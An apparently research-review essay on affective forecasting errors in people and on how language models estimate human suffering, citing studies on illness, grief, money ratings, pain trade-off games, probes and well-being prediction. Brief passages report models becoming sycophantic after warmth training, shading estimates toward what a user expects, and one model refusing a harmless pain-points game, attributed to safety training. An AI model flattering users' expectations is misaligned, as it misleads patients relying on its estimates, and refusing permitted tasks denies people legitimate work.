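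Both sides accept that people overestimate how much an event will affect their general mood. They disagree about how well people predict the strength of their feelings when they are thinking about the event. Lench, Levine and colleagues (2019), in *When and Why People Misestimate Future Feelings*, followed 643 students who were waiting for an exam grade and 706 Americans around the 2016 election. Participants predicted the intensity of their emotions better than how often they would feel them or how the event would affect their mood. The error about mood grew over time. A person may therefore correctly predict how much it will hurt to think of a loss but misjudge how much of the day they will spend thinking of it.

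Later work has found smaller errors for ordinary days, though their size depends on how researchers measure experience. In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026) had 209 people in Australia predict their feelings and then rate them nine times a day for a week. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average prediction for the next day's unpleasant feelings was 29.5. This matched how people remembered the day that evening, but was higher than the average of 23.7 from their ratings during the day. For the week as a whole, they had predicted 39.7.

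Moeck and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis by Mathieu and Gosling, which found that people misjudge the level of their future feelings, but that their predictions are better at showing who will feel worse than whom. Even so, Levine and colleagues report that the average correlation between predicted and actual feelings in that analysis was only 0.28, where 1 would be perfect.

Football games and exam grades are minor events. The philosopher L. A. Paul has argued that life-changing experiences, such as having a child, are especially hard to imagine in advance. In *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting*, Mathony and Messerli (2022) compared published forecasts for the two kinds of event and found that those for life-changing events were no less accurate. Their comparison assumes that the two kinds don't differ systematically in other ways, which is doubtful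 because a serious illness lasts much longer than a football game. Still, it suggests that the bias isn't limited to minor events.

### Illness

The best-known evidence on illness comes from patients on haemodialysis, who depend on a machine to filter their blood. In 2005, Riis and colleagues compared these patients' momentary reports of mood with those of healthy people. The Happier Lives Institute's review *Affective forecasting* (2022) reports that, on a scale from −2 to 2, the patients averaged 0.7 and the healthy people 0.8. The healthy people thought they would average −0.4 if they were on dialysis. The patients also overestimated the difference, predicting that they would average 1.2 if they were healthy.

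People misjudge other illnesses in a similar way. Walsh and Ayton asked healthy people how happy someone with a chronic condition such as diabetes, asthma or epilepsy would be. They guessed 3.9 on a scale from 1 to 9, but people with such conditions rated themselves 5.9, not significantly less than the healthy group's 6.3. Kidney patients waiting for a transplant expected their quality of life to rise by about 25 points out of 100 within a year, but it rose by only 15. They also remembered their life before the transplant as much worse than they had rated it at the time, so they would have overestimated how much the operation helped if they had relied on memory.

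These comparisons may understate how much illness hurts. Patients who take part in a study may be in better condition than those who don't, and people who have been ill for years may rate a day as good when a healthy person would rate it as poor. Mood ratings also leave out the hours on the machine and the risk of an early death, so a similar average mood doesn't make dialysis harmless. But these patients' own reports contradict an adviser who tells a frightened patient that life on dialysis will be mostly miserable.

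Hope of a cure may make it harder to adapt. Some bowel operations leave patients with an opening in the abdomen through which waste passes into a bag. The Happier Lives Institute describes a study in which patients were less satisfied with their lives if the operation could later be reversed than if it was permanent. The institute explains this by saying that people come to accept what they cannot change. The two groups may also have differed in other ways. Still, a forecast based only on the medical facts would have wrongly predicted that the patients with reversible operations would be more satisfied.

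### Losses that people do not fully get over

Early papers on forecasting sometimes made adaptation sound almost complete. Gilbert and colleagues wrote that common events typically affect well-being for little more than a few months, and that even paralysis or the loss of a child has less long-term effect than one might expect. The Happier Lives Institute also describes adaptation as nearly complete for most circumstances, but it cites work by the psychologist Richard Lucas finding that disability can lower well-being long term. It adds that unemployment and the death of a spouse affect happiness, more so for some people than others.

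A loss can leave a person permanently worse off and still be less terrible than they feared. An adviser who has learned that people adapt could easily overcorrect and promise someone who has just lost a job, or the use of their legs, that they will soon feel as they did before. The adviser would then be underestimating how long the loss will hurt, and might also treat practical help, such as finding new work, as less urgent than it is.

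Averages are especially misleading about grief. Many bereaved people carry on fairly steadily, others are very low for months and then recover, and in a minority the grief remains severe for years. Since 2022 the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses has included *prolonged grief disorder*, which can be diagnosed in adults only if the death happened at least a year earlier. Telling someone in that minority that most people feel better by now is accurate, but it predicts their own recovery poorly and may lead them to conclude that they don't need treatment.

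Grief can also be intense without dominating a person's general mood. Levine and colleagues describe a study in which people recorded their feelings in electronic diaries over several days, a few months before and a few months after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Their everyday mood was the same in both periods, but they reported intense anxiety, sadness and anger when asked about the attacks. A widower might likewise find a week tolerable on average but one hour of it unbearable. He would want to know about both, and he couldn't learn either from a single prediction of his happiness.

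### Which suffering people underrate and which they overrate

A person can show both the empathy gap and the impact bias about the same event. Someone facing an amputation might underrate the pain of the first week and overrate their unhappiness in the third year. As a rough rule, people underrate short, urgent physical suffering and overrate how unhappy a lasting change in their circumstances will make them.

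Attention may explain why the errors go in different directions. A craving takes up more attention than people expect, while a lasting change takes up less. A sighted person imagines thinking about blindness constantly, but a blind person spends much of the day thinking about other things. If this is right, the length of the suffering matters less than whether it keeps taking up attention.

Depression is a good test because it often lasts a long time but doesn't let attention move on. By the rough rule, people should overrate how bad it is, but on the attention account they should underrate it. The evidence in the Happier Lives Institute's review favours the attention account. In one study, people predicted that others would adapt better to depression than to paraplegia, though the reverse is more likely. In another, donors rated homeless people's psychological needs at 6.81 out of 10 and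 their physical needs at 8.84, whereas homeless people rated both at about 8.5.

The institute believes that charities and researchers neglect mental illness, but some of its evidence is weaker than it looks. For example, it cites a finding that symptoms of depression and anxiety are far more strongly associated with lower happiness than extreme pain is. Part of that result follows from how depression is defined, since low mood is one of its symptoms.

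Chronic pain is both bodily and lasting, so the rough rule doesn't settle whether people overrate or underrate it. The Happier Lives Institute expects people to underrate it, because they judge an illness by how bad it is at first and neglect how long it lasts. In one study it cites, people with chronic pain were less satisfied with their lives than people with severe physical impairments. This fits the idea that pain is harder to get used to than a disability that doesn't constantly demand attention. But the study didn't compare people's predictions with patients' experience, so it cannot show that healthy people underrate chronic pain.

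Withdrawal during a long taper can come in short episodes that add up to a long time. People who have had a colonoscopy judge it afterwards mainly by its worst moment and its last few minutes, and hardly by its length. Someone who remembers an earlier taper in the same way might recall one terrible night and forget six weeks of poor sleep, and so overrate the worst night and underrate the rest. This is an inference from a procedure that lasts less than an hour, not a finding about benzodiazepines.

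Fear is the clearest exception to the rule. It is short, bodily and pressing, yet Wilson and Gilbert say that people with a phobia of snakes and people about to make a parachute jump expect to feel worse than they do. They may already be afraid, rather than in a cold state, when they make the prediction. Such events are also easy to picture, as Loewenstein observed about visits to the dentist. Reassurance may therefore be more accurate than a warning before an injection or a tooth extraction.

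## How a language model arrives at an estimate of suffering

A language model's estimates of suffering depend on the text it learned from, its post-training and the wording of the question, since it has no hunger or craving of its own to project onto other people. Each of these three influences can distort an estimate, some upwards and some downwards. Researchers have tested several of them, but mostly with emotions or money and rarely with pain.

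### Errors that come from the text

Most people write about pain or withdrawal only afterwards, so a model that learns from their accounts probably underrates states that are hard to recall or imagine, such as craving, nausea and low mood. One test that nobody seems to have tried would use patient forums, where some people post during withdrawal and again months later. Researchers could train one copy of a small model on the early posts and another on the late ones, then compare both copies' estimates with ratings that patients gave while the feeling lasted. If writing from memory causes the error, the copy trained on the early posts should predict more suffering and come closer to the patients' ratings.

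The existing evidence is indirect. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared how models and people rate concepts. Models could learn the emotional side of a concept from language alone, but their knowledge of sensation and movement was poor. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) found that later models' ratings were close to people's on most dimensions but not on sensory ones. It also found features inside the models that tracked the sensory dimensions, so some of this knowledge may be present in the models but not reflected in their ratings. *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) suggests that sensations from inside the body are especially hard to learn from text. A model might therefore describe the anxiety of withdrawal well but the nausea badly.

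*Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025) compared the emotion words that people used in their own accounts with the words that models predicted for them. As expected, the models often chose a milder word, such as "angry" for "furious" or "afraid" for "terrified". However, all three models in this error analysis had been through post-training, which could also have taught them to use moderate language.

People use positive emotion words more often than negative ones in many languages, although bad events usually affect them more strongly than good ones. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, suggest that a model could learn this positive skew and so underrate losses compared with gains. To test this, researchers could measure the balance of positive and negative language in different training texts and check whether it predicts how much models underrate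 losses.

Some of the text that models learn from probably exaggerates suffering. Someone who tapered off a drug smoothly has little reason to write about it, while someone with months of symptoms may post every week. A model that learned from both should overestimate what the average patient goes through. The right way to check is to compare its estimate with a study in which every patient rated their symptoms, including those who had almost none. *Tears or Cheers?* (2026) found a loosely similar bias when models predicted how people would react to material that affects cultures differently. The models named striking emotions such as surprise too often and quieter ones such as contentment too rarely, though this finding concerns which emotions people feel rather than how much they suffer.

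A model might exaggerate how many patients have severe withdrawal from a drug and also understate how bad severe withdrawal from that drug is. These errors could cancel out in an overall rating, so a test should measure the model's estimates of frequency and severity separately.

Averaging over people causes a different problem. *Interoceptive Divergence* cites the view that language models learn a collective picture of experience rather than any one person's. Such a model could be right about the average patient but underestimate suffering in the patients who have it worst and overestimate it in those who barely suffer. A test can detect this error, called compression, only by comparing how much the model's predictions vary from person to person with how much people's real answers do.

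### Errors that come from post-training and wording

Post-training favours answers that people like, and people may like to hear that something won't hurt much. An agreeable model may also go along with what the user already expects, and so underrate withdrawal for a confident user and overrate it for a frightened one. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that such training also makes models more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with the user. A simple test is to present the same drug taper twice, once as a confident user and once as a frightened one, and compare the estimates.

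Safety training could lead a model to exaggerate pain, or to treat any pain as a reason to stop. Researchers can compare a base model with the assistant built from it to separate these effects from those of the text the model first learned from. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) made this comparison for probability estimates. It asked models how likely a plan was to succeed and, in a separate question, how likely it was to fail. The two answers should add up to 100 percent, and the paper counted any excess as optimism. Post-training lowered the optimism score in all five pairs of Qwen models, by 5.6 to 16.2 points, and raised it in all four pairs of Llama models, by 15.2 to 40.9 points.

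The score is a doubtful measure of optimism. A model that always put success at 80 percent and failure at 20 would score zero, even if 80 percent was far too high, while a model that overestimated both would count as optimistic. The score may partly reflect a tendency to rate whatever the question mentions as likely. Even so, post-training moved the same judgement in opposite directions in two families of models, so the effect of post-training on estimates of suffering is hard to predict.

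The wording of a case also affects a model's estimate. In the same study, switching a single sentence of background between good and bad changed the estimated probabilities by 20.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 for Claude Sonnet. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) found that English prompts often drew more intense emotional language from models than Chinese ones did, so an English-speaking patient might get a gloomier forecast than a Chinese-speaking one with the same symptoms. Translating a case and changing one detail at a time would show how much of an estimate depends on the wording.

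### How models rate gains and losses

Marks and Vollberg studied in detail how a model's ratings depend on whether the wording asks it to rate outcomes one at a time or together. They tested nine post-trained models and one base model. In the main task, the model was about to pick one of two shapes, with a 50 percent chance of winning or losing a stated sum between £0.20 and £12. It then rated how it would feel if that happened, from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). Each post-trained model did this in 30 separate runs, each with its own order of questions, to simulate 30 participants.

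Marks and Vollberg summarised the ratings with a *power law*:

strength of feeling = β × amount^ρ

The number β is the rating for £1, and the exponent ρ describes how quickly the rating grows with the amount. Doubling the amount doubles the rating if ρ is 1, but adds only about 15 percent to it if ρ is 0.2. Gains and losses each had their own β and ρ, and ratings of losses were negative.

When the models rated each outcome in a separate prompt, ρ ranged from 0.01 to 0.37. The models distinguished clearly between winning and losing but not between small and large sums. In the most extreme case, GPT-4o mini, the fitted curve gives about −29 for losing 20 pence and −31 for losing £12. The standard estimate of ρ for people is about 0.88, but it comes from their choices, not their ratings of feelings.

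Two of the models also rated outcomes with their own earlier answers in view, and in a third version rated all the outcomes in one prompt. In that last version the exponents rose to between 0.87 and 0.98. For Kimi K2.5, the fitted curves give roughly these ratings:

| How the model rated outcomes | Win £1 | Win £10 | Lose £1 | Lose £10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | +18 | +29 | −15 | −23 |
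| With earlier ratings in view | +11 | +40 | −13 | −42 |
| All in one prompt | +5 | +42 | −6 | −44 |

Losing ten times as much felt about one and a half times as bad in the first version and more than seven times as bad in the last. A second task about share prices produced the same pattern.

Comparing outcomes may have made the models' ratings proportional without improving their judgment of feelings. In 25 of its 30 runs with all the outcomes in one prompt, GPT-5 nano repeated the amounts, rating a £12 win +12 and a £12 loss −12, which is little evidence of how anyone would feel. The scale also ended at 50, so a high rating for a small win left little room to rate larger wins higher. Marks and Vollberg didn't repeat the task with an open-ended scale.

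Eight of the nine post-trained models rated the happiness from a £1 gain as stronger than the unhappiness from a £1 loss. Gemini 3 Flash rated small gains at about +38 on average and small losses at about −10, and it rated large gains at nearly +50 and large losses at about −25. The exception, Llama 3.1 70B, rated losses more strongly below about £2 and gains more strongly above it. People who did a similar task rated gains and losses about equally, and people usually give losses more weight when they make choices. The limits of the scale can't explain the difference, because it had as much room for unhappiness as for happiness.

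The skew may come from the training text rather than from agreeable post-training, because the base model, Llama 3.1 405B, showed the same pattern. Its average fitted rating was +41 for winning £5 and −32 for losing it. But this is only one model, and Marks and Vollberg tested it earlier, with slightly different prompts that didn't mention the 50 percent chance. The provider withdrew the model before they could test it again.

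The ratings did little to explain the models' choices. When the models chose between a gamble and a guaranteed amount, five of them took the gamble at least 94 percent of the time when it paid more on average. Across the nine post-trained models, a loss counted between 0.88 and 1.59 times as much as an equal gain, compared with about twice as much in people. Marks and Vollberg then tried to predict choices from each simulated participant's own ratings. When a model had its earlier ratings in its context, the ratings predicted Kimi K2.5's choices better than a single formula based on money did, but not better than money formulas fitted to each participant separately. For GPT-5 nano, the ratings predicted choices much worse than the single formula did.

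This means that a model's rating of an outcome is a poor guide to what it will choose. It doesn't prove that the models rate outcomes by one standard and choose by another, because a choice always puts outcomes side by side, and the preference for gains mostly disappeared from the ratings too when the models could compare outcomes.

The experiment also differs from advice about suffering. It involved only money, and never more than £12. The prompts asked how the model itself would feel, not how a user would feel, and there was no correct answer to check the ratings against. If ratings of pain followed the same pattern, a model that considered one taper at a time might rate six bad weeks as only slightly worse than one. This is a reason to test estimates of suffering with both separate and joint questions.

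### Whether pain words change choices

Keeling and colleagues found that mentioning pain can change a language model's choice. In their game, models picked 1, 2 or 3 and earned that many points, but were told that picking 3 would also bring a momentary pain of a stated strength. All nine models picked 3 in every run when the prompt didn't mention pain, but every model gave up points at least some of the time when it did.

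The strength of the pain affected the models' choices less consistently. Only three of the nine models showed a clear threshold when the prompt gave the strength as a number from 1 to 10. With verbal descriptions, Command R+ avoided "extremely intense" pain but took the points again when the pain was "excruciating", probably because it misjudged the word. Claude 3 Opus often refused to play when the pain was extremely intense, and objected to encouraging self-harm. Keeling and colleagues suggest that safety training may make some models avoid all pain even if they can tell mild pain from severe.

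Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, studied one such model, Gemma 2 9B. In the same game, it picked the painful option in only 2 of 897 valid answers, whatever the stated strength of the pain. They then used a simple statistical model, called a probe, to estimate that strength from Gemma's *activations*, the numbers the network computes as it processes a prompt. When the pain was given as a number, the probe accounted for at best about 81 percent of the variation, using activations from the part of layer 15 that passes information between words. When the pain was described in words, the order from mild to excruciating was easiest to recover from the first few layers. The model therefore had information about the strength of the pain that barely affected its choices.

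The prompt stated the number, so the probe's success may show only that the model's activations preserved it. Bianco and Shiller also fitted and scored the probe on the same prompts, and they examined only the first 16 of 42 layers. When they shifted the activations from pain towards pleasure, the model's preference between the options changed noticeably only if the shift was large. The experiment shows that a model can encode the strength of a pain without using it, but not that the model understands how bad the pain would be.

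Models may have learned to avoid the word "pain". Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, replaced pain and pleasure with outcomes specific to AI, such as shutdown, free time or less computing power. They found no trade-off in 26 of 48 combinations of model and outcome. This is consistent with models reacting to the word, but they may also just not treat a shutdown as bad.

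A model's internal response to pain may not concern the user's pain. *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) reports a pattern of activations that distinguishes descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and similar states. The pattern became stronger when someone threatened or insulted the model, and fell below its normal level when a user was suffering. Of 21 kinds of conversation, those about a user's physical pain produced the weakest response. The cause is unclear, because threats against the model and a user's grief differ in many ways besides who gets hurt. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) found the same difference between model and user in some early and middle layers, but contrary results in the late ones.

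Ferrara also added the pain pattern to models and asked them whether anything had changed. Qwen2.5-32B never named pain in 2,880 trials with this or another pattern added, although a probe could tell pain from sadness almost perfectly. Asking a model what it detects may therefore miss information it contains.

### Whether testimony is enough

All of a language model's information about pain comes from people's reports. These may be enough for giving advice. An adviser needs to know that a kidney stone is much worse than a stubbed toe, roughly how long it lasts and what people would give up to avoid it, but doesn't need to know what it feels like. Most doctors learn this about most illnesses from their patients, and a model has been trained on far more accounts than any doctor has heard.

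Some people have never felt pain because of a rare inherited condition. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* notes that when they watch others in pain, two brain regions that usually respond to a person's own pain still become active. According to a British Psychological Society summary of the same research, these patients seemed to compensate by imagining the other person's point of view. This suggests that people can respond to others' pain without ever having felt pain themselves, though brain activity doesn't show whether they judge its severity correctly. They also have bodies and other unpleasant feelings to draw on, so they are an imperfect parallel for a language model.

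One argument against relying on testimony is that words like "unbearable" and "eight out of ten" get their meaning from feelings the speaker has had. Someone who has never felt anything similar can learn that eight is worse than seven, but perhaps not how much worse. L. A. Paul argues that people cannot properly judge life-changing experiences, such as parenthood, before having them. If so, a model would seem to be in the same position with every bodily feeling.

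People also report what they did because of their suffering, such as calling an ambulance, giving up a job or paying to make something stop. These sacrifices can give meaning to a scale of suffering without anyone having to share the feeling. But sacrifices also depend on the state a person is in, as with the opioid users who put a higher price on the same future dose when they were craving. Even if a model learned both prices, that might not determine which one it should use.

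Having had an experience doesn't reliably correct people's predictions either. The studies of new mothers and of anaesthesia in labour, like Mathony and Messerli's comparison of forecasts, weaken the claim that only someone who has had an experience can predict how others will rate it, but they don't show that someone who has never had any experience at all could do so.

Much of the disagreement is about the quality of the testimony. A rating that a patient gives while suffering is also testimony, and it avoids most errors of memory. In Cho and Koshiyama's study, the models' bias disappeared when the scenario stated the true rate, because the models repeated it. Accurate figures about suffering might similarly correct a model's estimate even if the model doesn't understand the feeling they describe.

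The two sides make different predictions about a model that has plenty of momentary reports to learn from. If testimony is enough, its estimates for new patients should become about as accurate for nausea and craving as for sadness and fear. If bodily experience is necessary, its estimates for nausea and craving should remain worse however many reports it has read.

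## How model estimates compare with what people report feeling

Researchers have compared models' estimates of feelings with two kinds of rating. Some come from observers who judge the emotion in a text or picture, and others come from the people who had the feeling. Only the people's own ratings can show whether a model misjudged what they felt. Models' estimates closely match observers' ratings on simple material. They match people's own ratings much less closely, but expert observers also have trouble judging what other people feel.

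Most of the studies report a *correlation*, which is 1 if two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. A model's ratings can correlate perfectly with patients' own and still be wrong about the level of pain, for example if every rating is exactly three points too low.

### Agreement with observers

*Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues, 2025) compared models' ratings of words and pictures with existing ratings from large groups of people. For words, GPT-4o's average ratings of happiness, anger, sadness, fear and disgust correlated with people's at 0.89 to 0.93. Correlations were lower for arousal, meaning how calming or stirring something is, at 0.59 to 0.81. Repeated runs of the same model differed less from one another than people did. These ratings capture what a word like "funeral"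 suggests to most readers, which is much easier to learn from text than how a particular widow feels at a funeral.

Models do worse when the emotion is less obvious. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared how often people and four models chose each of 28 labels for 2,000 Reddit comments. Three of the models used negative labels too often, choosing disapproval, for example, 16 to 27 percentage points more often than people did. The fourth, Qwen3-8B, labeled too many comments neutral.

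In interviews with people at risk of schizophrenia, by contrast, a model underestimated anxiety and depression relative to a clinical rating scale, according to *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity in Patients At Risk* (2025). A model that overestimates negativity in short comments might still miss distress in a clinical conversation.

### When experts and patients disagree

Experts can agree about a patient and still be wrong. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation* (Kaliosis, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) used recorded interviews with 1,437 people who had responded to the attack on the World Trade Center. Each had also filled in a standard questionnaire about symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Eleven models estimated each person's questionnaire score from what the person said, and two human experts did the same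 for 187 of the interviews.

The two experts agreed almost perfectly with each other (0.96, where 1 is complete agreement), but their estimates correlated with the patients' own scores at only 0.44. On the same interviews, Llama 3.1 70B's estimates correlated with the patients' scores at 0.53, and GPT-5's at 0.59. If the researchers had used the experts as their standard, they would have counted some of GPT-5's better estimates as mistakes.

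GPT-5's estimates were still far from accurate for many patients. On the full set of interviews, their correlation with patients' own scores was about 0.44 when the model had no examples to learn from. Some of this error comes from the interviews and the questionnaire rather than the model. A patient may leave out nightmares in an interview and report them on the questionnaire, and two patients with similar symptoms may use its scale differently. The questionnaire also seems to have missed some information that the interviews contained, because GPT-5's estimates helped slightly to predict how severe patients would say their symptoms were about a year later, even after Kaliosis and colleagues took the current score into account.

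Experts may prefer a model's description of a feeling to the person's own. For *Fluent but Unfeeling*, researchers hid the words that Reddit users had chosen for their own emotions. GPT-4o recovered the exact word in 31 percent of cases. Its word had the same profile of basic emotions as the writer's in 39 percent of cases, or 44 percent when the prompt included four similar posts. Without knowing which word was whose, three specialists in emotion then judged 213 posts where the profiles differed. By majority vote, they preferred the model's word for 97 posts and the writer's for 89.

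The specialists were unanimous on only 36 percent of the posts, so the result is weak evidence of which word was better. Writers can also choose a word carelessly, but a specialist who finds "anxious" more plausible than "terrified" hasn't shown that the writer was merely anxious. The models tended to pick milder words, but not always. They often wrote "grateful" where people had written "thankful", which the researchers consider the weaker feeling, and they overused "overwhelmed".

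### Life satisfaction

The largest comparisons of model estimates with people's own answers concern life satisfaction, which is a judgement of life as a whole rather than of momentary suffering. Someone with a toothache may reasonably rate their life 8 out of 10. The data include tens of thousands of answers from people who are ill, poor or out of work, so these studies can show how well a model estimates such people's life satisfaction, though not whether it can predict a bad night of withdrawal.

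*Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 1,000 World Values Survey respondents from each of 64 countries. The models estimated each person's life satisfaction from their age, education, income, health and other characteristics. Estimates from Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o mini were off from people's own answers by 1.57 points on average, and those from Gemma 3 27B, the least accurate, by 1.80. A simple regression, which adds up a fixed effect for each characteristic, was off by 1.37.

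The models did worse than the regression, even though they were trained on an enormous amount of text about human happiness and the regression used only the survey. The regression did have an advantage, because the researchers fitted it to the answers of 80 percent of the respondents before testing it on the rest, and they didn't fit the models to any of the answers. The models also had to answer on a scale from 0 to 10, while the survey's scale starts at 1, which may have added a little to their errors.

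All the methods made their largest errors for people who rated their lives at 4 or below. They also did badly for people who gave a rating of 10, and were most accurate for people who gave ratings between 6 and 8. The pattern was stronger in the language models than in the regression.

The models also misjudged how much different circumstances matter. All four exaggerated how much poor health and unemployment lower life satisfaction, and three exaggerated the benefit of education. They underestimated the importance of income and of how much freedom people feel they have over their lives. An adviser that made these errors would be too gloomy about an illness and too relaxed about a change such as moving to a care home where staff decide when residents eat and sleep. But the survey can't establish what causes what, because people who are unhappy for other reasons may also feel less free.

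The models predicted much smaller differences in satisfaction between countries than people reported. After accounting for income, health and similar characteristics, Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that reported satisfaction in other countries ranged from 2.1 points below that in the United States to 1.0 above. The predicted differences were mostly within half a point. The models therefore overestimated satisfaction in countries such as Ethiopia and Zimbabwe and underestimated it in Mexico and Colombia, so raising or lowering every prediction by the same amount would have helped some people and harmed others.

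The researchers tried to correct one of these errors by telling Claude 3.5 Haiku that average life satisfaction is typically lower in Sub-Saharan countries than in most other regions. Claude had rated people in Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe as about as satisfied as comparable Americans, or more satisfied. After being told this, it lowered those ratings, but not enough. Its predictions for Latin America and other regions also changed, although the added finding was about Sub-Saharan countries.

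### Compression

*Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (Powdthavee, 2026) repeated the exercise in September 2026 with six newer models and 93,901 people from 66 countries and territories. The models got the relationship between income and satisfaction roughly right. For each step up a ten-step income scale, satisfaction was 0.22 points higher in people's answers and 0.24 to 0.28 points higher in the models' predictions. The older models had understated the effect of income, but the two results aren't strictly comparable because the earlier analysis held people's other circumstances constant.

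The predictions varied far too little from person to person. The table gives the average standard deviation (how widely answers are spread) among people in the same income group.

| Source | Spread of answers | Compression |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2.17 | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.64 | 24% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.02 | 53% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.98 | 55% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 0.95 | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.90 | 59% |
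| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.86 | 60% |

Gemini's wider spread may be partly due to its settings. Powdthavee switched off step-by-step reasoning in GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen but left Gemini at its default, and he advises caution in comparing the models.

Compression matters even when a model's average estimate is right. In an invented example, five patients tapering off a benzodiazepine rate their worst discomfort of the week from 0 to 10. A model predicts the right average but compresses the ratings by 60 percent, so each prediction is only 40 percent as far from the average as the patient's real rating.

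| | Ana | Ben | Carla | David | Eva | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's own rating | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| Model's prediction | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

If the clinic slows the taper for anyone whose discomfort would be above 7, Eva needs a slower one. But the model predicts 6 for her, and nobody qualifies based on its predictions. The model also slightly overestimates Ana's and Ben's discomfort, so they might put off a taper that they would have found easy.

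Some compression is unavoidable, because no description of a person contains everything that affects how they feel. If a method makes the best possible guesses from incomplete information, and its guesses are right on average at every level, then

spread of guesses = correlation with the real answers × spread of the real answers

If guesses and answers have a correlation of 0.5, the best guesses vary half as much as the answers, a compression of 50 percent. Simple regressions also compressed the survey answers. Powdthavee asked each model to answer as the person "would most likely answer", which discourages unusual answers, and he collected only one prediction per person. Compression alone therefore doesn't prove that a model misunderstands people, but it does make a single number a poor basis for decisions about those who suffer most.

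Stretching the predictions afterwards restores their spread but doesn't identify the people at the extremes. Kaliosis and colleagues adjusted their models' PTSD estimates to resemble the distribution of real scores. For Llama 3.1 70B, this cut the average error from 10.95 points to 8.25, but the correlation with patients' scores barely changed, from 0.426 to 0.434. For GPT-5, whose original estimates were more accurate, the average error grew from 7.89 to 8.49. In the example, stretching would correct Eva's estimate only because it was already the highest.

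The models did better at reproducing which groups' answers vary most. Unemployed people's answers were 1.25 times as spread out as those of people with jobs, and the ratio in the models' predictions was between 1.12 and 1.38. The models also predicted very low satisfaction in broadly the right income groups, although they often misjudged how common it was. Powdthavee suggests that such patterns could show where collecting answers from real people matters most. An adviser could also use them to identify users whose circumstances affect people very differently, and ask those users more questions.

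### The same event in different people

A model may also estimate the same feeling differently depending on who has it. *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups* (Hou, Daumé and Rudinger, 2025) used 6,050 short accounts that people had written about emotional events in their own lives. The researchers told four openly available models to answer as a member of some group, such as a white person or a person from Japan, and to rate the intensity of the writer's emotion from 0 to 100. They varied the writer's stated race, nationality or religion.

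Three of the models usually gave the same events higher ratings when the writer belonged to the same group as the character the model was playing. The gap was largest in Llama 3.1 8B, at about 27 points for race, 29 for nationality and 37 for religion under the standard prompt. These figures are converted from the standard deviations that Hou and colleagues report.

Part of the gap may come from confusion about whose feelings the model was supposed to rate, since many accounts were in the first person. The racial gap fell to about 16 points when the researchers named the emotion in the account, and to about 13 when they also retold the account in the third person. The larger Llama 3.1 70B showed almost no gap on average, and for religion it often rated outsiders' emotions slightly higher.

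The experiment can't show which ratings were wrong, because it didn't compare them with the writers' own ratings of intensity. The models might have underrated outsiders' feelings, overrated insiders' feelings, or both. Few patients ask a chatbot to play a person of a particular race, and Young and Matthews found no clear racial bias in their pain cases. Still, the results resemble a known human bias. In O'Brien and Ellsworth's winter experiment, people stopped projecting their own cold onto someone else when that person had opposing political views.

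### Pain, craving and grief

No published study appears to have compared a model's forecasts of pain, craving or grief with what the same people later reported over days or weeks. This is the most important gap in the evidence, because advice about tapering a drug or about a bereavement depends on such forecasts. The closest studies measure pain at only one point in time or address a different question.

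Amidei, Nieto and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Capacity of Large Language Models to Assess the Chronic Pain*, compared how GPT-4 and two pain experts rated the severity of pain and suffering in 43 accounts by people with fibromyalgia, a condition that causes widespread chronic pain. Although instructed not to inflate its scores, GPT-4 gave an average of about 8.1 out of 10, while the experts averaged 7.4 and 7.3. GPT-4's ratings also varied less than the experts', as it seldom gave a 5 or lower and rarely gave a 10.

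The patients had also filled in a questionnaire about how fibromyalgia had affected them over the previous week. GPT-4's ratings of severity and disability correlated with these scores at 0.36 to 0.49, and the experts' ratings at 0.41 to 0.44. The questionnaire covers daily functioning and other symptoms as well as pain, and it uses a different scale, so the scores can't show whether GPT-4's average was too high. Clinicians tend to rate pain lower than patients do, so GPT-4's higher ratings, which Amidei and colleagues describe as a slight overestimate, may have been closer than the experts' ratings to the patients' own view.

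Two of the paper's authors, both pain specialists, later reviewed GPT-4's explanations and mostly agreed that an expert could have written them. Approval from outside specialists would also show only that professionals found the explanations convincing, and would not confirm that the patient's pain was an 8.

In *Assessing Pain Catastrophizing Through Free-Text Responses*, Lee, You and Dildine (2026) asked 91 adults with chronic pain who took opioids long term to write for ten minutes about their worst flare-up, a day with little pain or whatever came to mind. Four models then scored each text for *catastrophizing*, or dwelling on pain, magnifying its threat and feeling helpless about it. The models' scores correlated with those of human raters at 0.73 to 0.86.

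After writing, each participant held a hand in water at 4°C for up to two minutes and answered a questionnaire about catastrophizing during that test. The best model's scores correlated with these answers at only 0.22, and the other three models' scores did not correlate significantly. No model's scores tracked the pain intensity that participants reported. This is a difficult test, because someone who writes despairingly about last year's worst flare-up may cope calmly with cold water. The human raters who read the same texts largely agreed with the models, so they would probably not have done much better.

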